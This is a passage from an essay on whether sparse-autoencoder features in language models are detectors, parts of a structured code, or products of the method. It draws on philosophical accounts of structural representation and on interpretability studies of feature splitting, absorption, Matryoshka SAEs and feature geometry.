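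The body clocks that keep animals and plants in step with day and night fit both accounts, and Gallistel and Dretske each count them as representations. The Somalian cavefish, which has evolved in darkness for millions of years, has a clock with a period of 47 hours. This clock helps regulate the fish's metabolism but follows nothing outside the fish, so it fits neither account.

Morgan uses a plant, *Lavatera cretica*, to answer the objection that we can use a map when the place it shows is out of sight, whereas a receptor needs its stimulus. The plant turns its leaves overnight to face the point where the sun will rise, and its clock can keep this up for several days without sunlight. The clock is therefore a structural representation that works offline, in an organism that presumably doesn't imagine or plan anything. Receptors can work offline too, since cells in the early visual cortex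 seem to become active when people imagine a scene.

Morgan accepts that some of these matches are much richer than others, but thinks richness affects how much a state can express, not whether it represents. By this standard, the features of both weekday networks are receptors as well as structural representations, provided the networks use them. The table network's Monday feature has the same simple structure as the oil light, because it is on when Monday comes up and off otherwise.

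However, this structure lies in the states of a single feature. The structured-code view concerns relations between features, and the argument doesn't show that the table network has any that match the structure of the week. The argument works against Ramsey, who needs receptors to differ in kind from inner models, but it doesn't show that the two networks have the same organisation.

### Four conditions and a smoke alarm

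Stricter conditions might restore the distinction. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, examines what he considers the most demanding account available, by the philosopher Gładziejewski. It requires of a structural representation four things that are true of ordinary maps:

1. Structural similarity: its parts, and the relations between them, match those of the thing represented.
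2. Guidance of action: the system exploits this similarity when it acts on that thing.
3. Decouplability: it can do its work while the thing has no causal contact with it.
4. Error detection: the system can find out that the representation is wrong.

We can use a map to plan a trip to a city we have never been near, and we stop trusting a map if we keep getting lost when we follow it.

Facchin argues that some receptors meet all four conditions. He takes structural similarity from Morgan, but guidance of action is harder to establish. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had objected in 2017 that a thermostat does not use the similarity. If we shuffled the lengths of the strip so that they no longer increased with temperature, the thermostat would work just as well if each length still triggered the right response.

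Facchin replies that a receptor must also match its target in time. If a room goes from cold to warm to hot, the strip must pass through the corresponding states in the same order, even if the lengths are shuffled, or the thermostat will respond wrongly. He applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys' alarm calls, which must come in the order in which the predators appear.

This reply is ingenious but not very convincing. If each state occurs when its condition does, the states automatically follow the same order as the conditions, and later steps have nothing further to use. A monkey that hears the eagle call should take cover whether or not a snake call came before it.

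For the other two conditions, Facchin uses robots as examples. One had to follow a moving target by sight. When the target was out of view, a touch receptor that fed its noisy output back into itself made the robot spin until it found the target. Another robot, built by Bovet, compared the state of each sense with the state predicted from its other senses and its movements, and the mismatch drove its motors. It learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze. All the parts involved were simple receptors.

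Facchin concludes that Gładziejewski's conditions are too weak, though one could instead conclude that these receptors are representations. Facchin's argument uses an imaginary smoke alarm on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce heavy fumes, which stay near the floor and never reach the alarm. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while a fire burns and keeps the alarm ringing for a while afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge tracks the fumes without any contact with them. The engineer then adds a timer that silences the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms the fire, which lets the device correct its own errors.

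The capacitor now meets all four conditions, yet it works just as a battery would. Facchin infers that structural representations, like receptors, fail Ramsey's job description challenge. A defender could accept the capacitor as a very simple representation. Facchin answers that adding the timer did not change how the capacitor works. This answer is not decisive, because whether a part serves as a representation may depend on the system around it, as Sprevak argued about receptors.

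Nirshberg and Shapiro (2021) conclude that detectors and structural representations differ in degree, not kind. They too hold that indicating something is enough to be structurally similar to it. They also deny that structural representations have an advantage in determining what they represent. As Maley reports the argument, their reason is that the same structure usually matches many different things. But they agree with Shea that even if higher-pitched vervet calls happened to go with taller predators, the set of calls would not be a structural representation of the predators' heights. The table network is in the same position, since each of its seven features can match its own day without the set matching the week.

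### Four meanings of one term

In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* (2024), Facchin withdraws part of his earlier argument, the claim that receptors meet the conditions for maps. A map is a single object whose parts match the parts of a territory, but a single state of a thermostat has no such inner structure. He now thinks the parties to the dispute kept changing the subject without noticing, because "structural representation" had at least four meanings.

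On the map conception, one internal state must match its target part by part. On the simulation conception, the steps of a computation match changes in the target. On the space conception, a graded indicator's range of states matches the range of a quantity, as heights of mercury match temperatures. On the dynamics conception, an indicator's states follow one another in time as the target's do.

How the two weekday networks are classified depends on the conception chosen. Neither network has a map in this sense, because the vector for one day has no parts that stand for the other days. Both are simulations, because the step from Friday to Monday matches the passing of three days whether a table or a rotation produces it. Their features also fit the dynamics conception, because each fires when its day comes up. Only the space conception fits the circle network better than the other, because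 the circle network's directions are arranged like the week. Even that fit is loose, because the conception is meant for quantities that run from less to more, and the days of the week don't.

Maley objects that the simulation conception would include almost any computer program that represents anything. We cannot use it to distinguish a network that uses the geometry of its features from one that stores every answer separately.

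### Using a relation

In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga also thinks the two sides have misunderstood each other, and traces the confusion to what it means to use a structure. In a weak sense, a system uses a structure if the match helps to explain why each of its states occurs at the right time. Simple detectors use structures in this sense. In a stronger sense, the system must also use the relations between its states, as map readers do.

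His example of a simple detector is a cell that warns a cricket of the ultrasound from a hunting bat. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when ultrasound is present. If a drug raised this to 100 times but left the "on" and "off" states as reliable as before, the cricket's chances of escape would not change. The cricket therefore does not use this relation between the cell's states. The same seems true of a light receptor with many levels of activity. We can explain the receptor's success by listing each level with its corresponding light intensity and its effect, without mentioning any relation between levels.

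The table network's later layers are such a list. If we swap the directions for Tuesday and Friday throughout the network and move the table's entries along with them, all 49 answers remain correct. The circle network has no entries to move. After the same swap, one step on from Monday leads to the position that stands for Friday, and 22 of the 49 answers are wrong.

This test separates the networks only if the relevant relation is the angle between directions. Artiga also considers a bee that learns to associate yellow flowers with nectar. The link between its state for yellow and its state for sugar is useful because it matches a connection in the world, so he counts it as a relation the bee uses. By that standard, the table entry that leads from Friday to Monday is also such a relation, and changing it would produce a wrong answer. The table network therefore exploits relations between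 its features, but they are stored connections, not geometric ones. Artiga suspects that a definition this broad would cover perhaps any computation.

Shea has a stricter requirement that some component respond to the relation between two states and that the relation itself stand for something. Artiga gives a possible example from the brain. According to one hypothesis, neurons for "yellow" and "round" fire in sync when the same object has both properties, and other cells detect the synchrony.

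Surprisingly, the circle network fails this requirement. Its rotation takes in one day at a time, and no component compares the directions of two days. In Shea's terms its features are an organised family, like the firing rates that a neuron can add together. To get a structural representation we need a different reader, one that takes two days and computes

$$\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_k = \cos\frac{2\pi(j-k)}{7}$$

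The result is 0.62 for Monday and Tuesday and $-0.90$ for Monday and Thursday. If a later step uses this number to tell how far apart two days are, the angle between their features represents that distance. The features are the same as before, so whether they form a structural representation depends on how later steps use them.

Artiga discusses even stricter definitions, which require various mathematical operations on the states or the ability to work offline. The rat's place cells probably meet all of these. But he doubts that such definitions make structural representation a distinct kind. If the place cells are such a clear case because they work offline, the structural match may not be what makes them representations. The extra conditions can also occur separately. Body clocks, for example, can run offline without any component that compares their states.

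### Structure that nothing reads

In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley identifies structural with analogue representation and thinks we should settle what type a representation belongs to without asking what any computation does with it, or even what makes it a representation. On his account, a representation is analogue if some magnitude in it goes up or down with the magnitude it represents. He contrasts a column of liquid, which is taller at 74 degrees than at 73, with a digital display, where "74" is just a different pattern from "73". A grey-scale photograph is analogue in more dimensions, because its grey levels follow the brightness of the scene and positions in it follow positions in the scene.

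Maley does not let us invent a relation to make the match work. We could pair 0, 1 and 2 degrees with heights of 12, 44 and 5 centimetres, then define the "order" of the heights as 12, 44, 5. This technically preserves structure, but he rejects it because it ignores the order that heights already have. The table network fails for the same reason, since its directions are all equally far apart and only a stipulated order could match that of the week.

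The circle network is harder to classify. Maley counts the moving hand of a clock as analogue, and the rotation works in much the same way. But his definition relies on magnitudes with a fixed order from less to more, and weekdays have no such order because they repeat in a cycle. The number of days between two weekdays, counted the shorter way round, does have such an order, and the distance between their directions increases with it. If that number is the magnitude being represented, the circle counts as analogue, even in a network that never measures those distances.

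Mallory accepts part of Maley's account, including the point that several states may have the same content, but calls a representation structural only if a computation acts on the relations between states. An analogue format is useful even without such a computation, because a slight error in the state produces only a slight error in what it represents. On this view, the circle network is probably analogue but not structural, because its rotation never compares two days.

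A network that places the seven directions on the circle but still reads them with the lookup table separates the two positions most clearly. Its answers do not depend on the arrangement, so swapping Tuesday and Friday, along with their table entries, would again leave the answers unchanged. Maley could still call the features analogue, and therefore structural, if there were independent grounds for calling them representations. On Mallory's view, the circle is a structure that the network does not exploit.

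The visual cortex may be a real case of this kind. In area V1, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and Maley treats this as a standard structural representation. Artiga points out that the layout may exist only because keeping strongly connected cells close together saves energy. If so, we could move the cells without changing their connections, and the animal would see just as well.

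The disagreement is partly about words. Maley agrees that we have to look at downstream effects to find out whether something is a representation, but he wants to keep that question separate from the question of what type of representation it is. A simple wind gauge and the Norden bombsight, which has thousands of moving parts, both contain an analogue representation of wind speed, even though they perform very different computations with it. For SAE features, though, Mallory's usage is safer. If a researcher finds an orderly circle in a dictionary and calls it a structural representation, readers may think the network uses the circle, which only an experiment on later layers could show.

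### How much of the structure a network exploits

If the difference is one of degree, it matters much less whether a feature is a detector or part of a structural representation. We can still roughly measure how much of the relation between features the network uses by swapping two directions and counting the answers that become wrong. The swap makes none of the table network's 49 answers wrong, but 22 of the circle network's. A mixed network that used the rotation to add one day and the table for everything else would get 4 wrong. Any dividing line on this scale between detectors and structural representations would be arbitrary.

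Which relation the network uses also matters. If we kept the days in calendar order but bunched some of them together on the circle, the fixed rotation would no longer land on the right positions. A component that only had to identify which of two working days comes earlier in the week could be unaffected, because it could rely on order alone. Experiments on real features therefore have to change one relation at a time.

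This measure does not answer Ramsey's challenge. A wheel with seven teeth in a mechanical calendar also depends on the arrangement of its parts, and philosophers will disagree about whether it represents the week. Ramsey is fairly generous about what counts as a structural representation. Morgan notes that Ramsey would include a groove inside a toy car if it has the same shape as the road and steers the car along it. Facchin's capacitor example is a reason to be stricter.

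But how much a network exploits the structure affects its behaviour, whatever we decide about the word. Both networks answered all of the original 49 questions equally well. If asked what day comes ten days after Friday, the circle network can turn the vector through ten sevenths of a circle and arrive at Monday, but the table network has no entry for ten.

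## What feature splitting shows

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, it often has several narrower features in place of one broad feature from the smaller SAE. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting in 2023. The larger SAE could be uncovering finer distinctions that the network already makes, or the splitting could only reflect the number of features the researchers chose.

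### From one feature to eleven

The first reported example involved base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one feature for base64. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

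In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in the dictionary of about 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so not all of their additional features came from splitting.

Concepts that are more common in the training data are more likely to get their own feature. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting one when its frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features for the same chance.

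Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. They pointed out that split features have different effects on the model's output. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger dictionary, a narrower version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". This difference is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it seems, because a decoder direction fitted to a narrower set of passages will tend to promote the words typical of those passages, whether or not the network has a separate variable for them. The features also did not form a neat tree, since some split and then merged with parts of others.

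The three views lead to different expectations about larger dictionaries. If features are detectors, a larger dictionary should add narrow detectors and leave the broad ones working. If features are parts of a structured code, broad and narrow features should both appear, and later layers should use the relation between them. If features are products of the method, a broad feature should survive only where keeping it lowers the SAE's loss, even if the network relies on the broad distinction.

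### The feature that skips "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested these expectations on spelling, where the right answer for every word is known. They prompted the language model Gemma 2 2B to name a word's first letter, after a few worked examples such as "tartan" and T. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the words' activation vectors, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched it.

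One dictionary of about 16,000 features contained a feature that looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although a probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A feature that responds to variants of the word "short" fired instead.

The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed the general feature's role on that word.

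They then checked whether the model used the S component that the "short" feature had absorbed. They switched off features one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for S over other letters fell. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. If they removed the S component from its decoder direction beforehand, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore uses the S direction to spell "short", even though the feature that seems to track that direction does not activate.

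The "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short" and certain other words, which contradicts the detector view's prediction that broad detectors keep working. Someone could relabel the feature "starts with S, except in 'short' and certain other words", but the exceptions would depend on which words happened to get their own features in that dictionary. The dictionary view predicts such gaps. The structured-code view is partly right, since later layers do depend on the S direction, but a researcher could not tell from this feature when that direction is present.

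Chanin and colleagues measured how often this happens among words whose first letter the probe gets right. The absorption rate is the share of these words on which no feature for the letter activates and one other feature clearly represents the letter instead. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones trained on Llama and Qwen models, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably understates the problem, because it misses cases where the general feature activates weakly or several other features together represent the letter. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used a related measure and reported a rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard design, with an average of 40 features active per token.

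### Why the penalty rewards silence

Chanin and colleagues also proved, for a simple case, that absorption lowers the loss. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction for a general property, "starts with S", and $\mathbf{s}$ the direction for a specific one, "is the word 'short'". The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The specific property never occurs without the general one, so the activation vector for "short" is $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$, while the vector for other words starting with S is just $\mathbf{g}$.

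Now take an SAE with two features and no biases, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

$$\mathbf{e}_1 = \mathbf{g} - \delta\mathbf{s}, \quad \mathbf{e}_2 = \mathbf{s}, \quad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{g}, \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{s} + \delta\mathbf{g}$$

On the word "short", the first feature has activation $1-\delta$ and the second has activation 1. The reconstruction is

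$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{g} + (\mathbf{s} + \delta\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$$

which is exact for every value of $\delta$. The total activation is $2-\delta$, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at full absorption, where the general feature is silent. Other words in S are unaffected, since the first feature still fires on them with activation 1.

The saving given in the proof is too large, because the second decoder direction grows from length 1 to length $\sqrt2$. If the penalty depends on length, as it did for Templeton and colleagues, full absorption reduces it from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$, not to $\lambda$. An SAE saves the same amount by giving red triangles a single feature.

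Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data to see whether they would learn this solution. When four properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific property occurred only with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general property into the specific property's feature. The properties' directions were at right angles in both cases, so the absorption came from the pattern of occurrence. When the general property's strength varied a little, absorption was partial, and the general feature fired at only 0.22 when both properties had strength 1.

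Absorption also changes the geometry of the dictionary. In the proof, the network stores the two properties at right angles, but after full absorption their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. A map of the dictionary would therefore place "short" close to "starts with S". Supporters of the structured-code view cite neighbouring features with related meanings as evidence, but in a case like this the SAE creates the closeness.

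### New features and refined ones

Absorption concerns gaps in a single dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is complete, unique and atomic, where atomic means that the units do not break down into smaller parts. Bricken and colleagues' "true features" would be such a set.

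Their first method, SAE stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used a rule of thumb. They counted a feature as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Features above the threshold mostly refined what was already there. (For a pair of Gemma dictionaries, a threshold of 0.4 worked better, so the boundary is only approximate.)

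They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, or 43 per cent, were new compared with the smallest. (Bussmann and colleagues, citing the same work, give a figure of one-third when a dictionary doubles in size.) One of the new features fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the new features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, roughly half of the difference in error between the two dictionaries.

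Leask and colleagues could not simply add the other features, so they grouped each one with the old features it resembled and replaced the old features in each group with the new ones. They moved in steps from 768 features to 12,288 by first adding new features and then making these replacements. Reconstruction improved on average at both stages, and the replacements tended to reduce the number of active features.

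We would expect the new features on the detector view, since a small dictionary cannot represent everything in the text. The refined features fit the dictionary view better, because they describe much the same information with fewer active features. Some of the refined features also resembled several features in the smaller dictionary. This would happen if the larger dictionary combined features, as in the colour-and-shape example, but not if it simply split them.

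### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. This meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from a few parts. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE, with 2,304 parts available and about four active per direction. Its reconstructions explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

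Many of the parts were easy to interpret. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

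The parts resembled the features of ordinary SAEs with dictionaries of similar size. When the team replaced each part with the nearest feature from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. They concluded that small dictionaries are incomplete, that many features in large ones are not atomic, and that no size is likely to give a canonical set. They advised trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They left open whether canonical units exist, and they did not study dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

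These results support the dictionary view's claim that the researcher's choice of dictionary size affects how finely features divide the text. Absorption would also produce the capital-E component of "Einstein" if the Einstein feature had taken over the role of a feature for that letter. But a direction with parts may still be a network variable, like Bushnaq's "elephant" direction. A meta-SAE could break that direction into pieces such as "furry" without showing whether the model reads the whole, the pieces or both. Like any SAE, the meta-SAE is also trained to favour sparse descriptions, and it left almost half of the variance unexplained.

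### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

If the training objective causes absorption, changing the objective should reduce it. Bussmann and colleagues did this with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE has one list of features, but its first few thousand must rebuild the activation vector on their own, and so must several longer stretches of the list. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss is

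$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Instead of a penalty, a cap on the average number of active features kept the code sparse.

The spelling example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the feature for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" comes later. If the first feature doesn't fire on "short", the smallest reconstruction contains neither property and has an error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1. An ordinary SAE only has to make the full reconstruction accurate, which it can do whether or not the first feature fires.

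In the experiment, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, with 40 features active on average. It needed one feature per first letter, while BatchTopK needed about three. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42 per cent of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions and 55 per cent in BatchTopK's, which suggests that the Matryoshka SAE's features had less in common. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72.

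For a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept the broad feature intact alongside the narrow ones.

This result strongly supports the dictionary view's explanation of absorption, because only the SAE's training changed, not the network. It also partly defends the detector view, since gaps in a broad detector may be faults of the older SAEs that better training can fix.

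The lower absorption rate does not prove that the network contains the hierarchy. The new loss favours broad features early in the list whenever they help to rebuild vectors, whether or not later layers use them. Experiments by Chanin and colleagues give separate evidence that the model uses first-letter features, but Bussmann and colleagues did not run such a test for "female words". Their absorption scores come from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests that measures how much of the probe's direction each feature carries, instead of switching features off. This measure works in late layers, where switching features off has little effect, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the features.

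Matryoshka SAEs did less well in a test on models that play board games, where researchers know which facts about the board an SAE should recover. They recovered about as many of these facts as other designs did, and somewhat fewer when many features were active. The levels of the hierarchy also depend on how many nested dictionaries the researcher chooses. Absorption was worse with three dictionaries than with five. With ten it was slightly better than with five, but automatic explanations of the features were less accurate. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting also does not guarantee that the same useful features recur at different sparsity levels.

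Researchers have continued to build hierarchy into SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a tree, and *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) allows graphs of mixed shapes, which seems closer to the splitting and merging in the first reports. When the design requires a tree, finding one is not evidence that the network contains one. These designs have also been tested mostly on first letters, which is a narrow basis for judging them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test to families of concepts, which would help show how far the spelling results generalise.

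### Do broad features come back?

The best evidence that larger dictionaries do more than split features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that each activation vector is a sum of a few "atoms" from a fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active features than the atoms do, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs. They also prove that a dictionary should recover more of the atoms as it grows, starting with the most common, if it allows the right number of active features.

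The uniqueness proof requires that every combination of atoms occur and that their strengths vary freely. The coloured shapes meet neither condition, because nothing is both red and blue and every property has strength 1. The proof therefore does not cover the cases that worry sceptics most, and its relevance depends on how often real activations resemble those cases.

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 73 per cent of the decoder directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. When they compared firing patterns instead, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent.

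This fits the detector view better than the idea that every broad feature breaks up as the dictionary grows. It doesn't conflict with the stitching results, because most of a small dictionary's features can persist while many of the larger dictionary's features are new. However, matching directions can hide absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the general feature's decoder direction doesn't change even when the feature stops firing on "short".

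The same thing happened to a feature for texts that begin with "a". In the smallest dictionary, it fired on 96 per cent of texts that begin with "ab". In the dictionary of 2,048 features, the corresponding feature had almost the same direction but fired on only 24 per cent, and a separate "ab" feature fired on most of the rest. In much larger dictionaries, a good detector for "a" returned, as the theory predicts.

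But the two largest dictionaries could also use 128 features at a time, while those with up to 4,096 features could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. Researchers set that limit when they train the SAE, so this still supports the dictionary view, except that sparsity matters more than size. Relaxing sparsity may make features less precise, though. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling task, SAEs with more active features missed fewer words but gave more false alarms.

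The largest dictionary for one model contained 114,762 pairs in which one feature appeared to be a more specific version of another. One chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane. These pairs fit the structured-code view, on which broad and narrow features should coexist, but they come from correlations between firing patterns. Because the embedding is the model's final output, there are no later layers in which to test whether the model uses these relations.

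In their meta-SAE analysis, Leask and colleagues treated large-dictionary features as mixtures of small-dictionary ones. Peng and colleagues also worked in the reverse direction. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, they found one that fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* films, and they described it as a mixture of separate features from the largest dictionary. Both descriptions can be accurate, because two sets of vectors can often each be written in terms of the other. Deciding which set contains the network's variables requires evidence about how the network uses them.

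### Curves that use up features

The argument about atoms assumes that properties are separate items, each with its own direction. Some properties may instead vary continuously along a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines what happens in that case as the dictionary grows.

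They treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ SAE features among the network's properties. If property $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ features, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that property. A separate, all-or-nothing property needs only one feature. A second would not reduce its loss, so a larger dictionary spends its extra features on rarer properties, and $N$ features find $N$ properties.

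Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that each feature fired on its own arc. Adding features made the arcs narrower and lowered the loss slightly, and the loss could keep falling until the circle had dozens of features. If the circle is common enough in the data, splitting it further can lower the loss more than learning a feature for a rare property.

To see how serious this could be, they assumed that the frequency of the $i$-th most common property falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each property falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of properties found grows only as

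$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many properties. In a simulation where only the most common property was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million properties. Nearly all the other features represented that manifold.

Each feature on such a curve would look like a good detector for a narrow range of values, but the number of ranges would depend on the dictionary, as the dictionary view predicts. The arcs would still follow the order of the values, as the structured-code view predicts, but this would not show whether the network uses that order.

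Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. The strongest evidence against it comes from their own artificial data. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as position around it, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension. The researchers think real activations are more like these points, since properties occur with different strengths. They also looked for the nearly parallel decoder directions that finely divided curves would produce. These were rare in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and in the one dictionary they examined closely, each live feature in such a pair had a dead feature as its nearest neighbour.

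## Whether the network uses the geometry of its features

Templeton and colleagues looked for features whose decoder directions are close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The nearest ones fire on other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and features for tourist attractions in France and Scotland are further still.

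An arrangement like this could support three claims. The weakest is that the directions are not random. A stronger claim is that the arrangement reflects something in the world, such as how closely two places are related. The strongest is that the network uses the arrangement in its computation, so its output would change if the directions were arranged differently, even if every feature still fired on the same text. The neighbours of the bridge feature clearly support the first claim and loosely support the second. They are not evidence for the third, because the list of neighbours is calculated from the dictionary alone.

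Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for non-random structure at three scales in the language model Gemma 2 2B. At the smallest scale they searched for parallelograms and trapezoids, in which the step from Austria to Vienna, for example, runs parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. They found mostly noise among SAE features. They then examined the model's own activations for words and found that a leading direction tracked word length, which distorts the shape because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other names. Removing such directions made the shapes much clearer. However, the removal method uses knowledge of which word pairs share a relation, so some improvement was to be expected.

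At the middle scale, they grouped about 16,000 features by how often they fired within the same stretch of 256 tokens, ignoring their directions. These groups occupied separate regions of the space. Features for code and mathematics, for instance, were close together. The match between these groups and groups based on direction was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave. At the largest scale, the features as a whole spread much further in some directions than in others.

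These tests leave little doubt that the arrangement is not random. Li and colleagues call their groups of features "functional" only because the features in each group fire in the same documents. The experiments did not test whether later layers respond to how close two features are. An SAE can also create some of the closeness itself, for example when a specific feature absorbs the direction of a general one.

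### What superposition leaves unexplained

Jake Mendel of Apollo Research argued in 2024 that superposition alone does not predict such an arrangement. In the basic theory, feature directions overlap only because there is no room for all of them to be perpendicular, so it should make no difference which features overlap with which.

Mendel imagines that SAEs have become perfect, with exact reconstructions and precise labels. One researcher tells another what every feature fires on and how strongly, and adds that the directions are a random, nearly perpendicular set. The second researcher builds a substitute activation space from this description. Mendel thinks a model could do less with the substitute because, for example, its weekday features would not lie in calendar order. Sending the decoder's matrix as well would restore the order, but it would not explain anything, because the matrix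 is a huge table of numbers that neither researcher understands.

The argument shows that something besides crowding must account for the arrangement. Mendel assumes, but the argument does not show, that a model would work less well without it. Another of Mendel's thought experiments suggests how an orderly set of features could arise even if the model does not compute with them. Suppose the distance between any two sentences in a space equals their difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would then lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. An SAE could pick out both clusters, although they result only from how the space is laid out.

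A reader objected that one version of the theory can describe any arrangement of directions. Specifying all the cosine similarities between directions fixes their layout, apart from rotation or reflection, so the task is to predict those similarities from something else.

The geometry may come from the statistics of text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that research on superposition has mostly used artificial data in which properties occur independently. They instead had models store, in superposition, which words occur in passages of internet text. Clusters of related words and cyclical structures appeared, especially in models trained with weight decay, which keeps weights small. Elhage and colleagues had noticed in 2022 that correlations distort the regular shapes of their toy models and sometimes merge two properties into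 one. These effects make sense because interference does less harm between words that usually occur together, since each word raises the reading for the other mostly when the other is present anyway.

If this is right, superposition can produce orderly geometry, provided the data is realistic. But the geometry is then weaker evidence that the network computes with it, because an arrangement that arises from which words occur together would exist whether or not any later layer used it.

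### Circles for weekdays and months

The best-known orderly arrangement comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They suspected that a model represents some things in a plane or a larger space rather than along a single direction. They call such a representation irreducible if it cannot be split into two independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a location, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog.

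An SAE has no single feature for a plane. The SAE tends to cover the plane with many features that point in similar directions, because the sparsity penalty discourages using several features at once. Engels and colleagues therefore sorted the features of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then rebuilt the model's activation vectors from each group's features alone and plotted the results.

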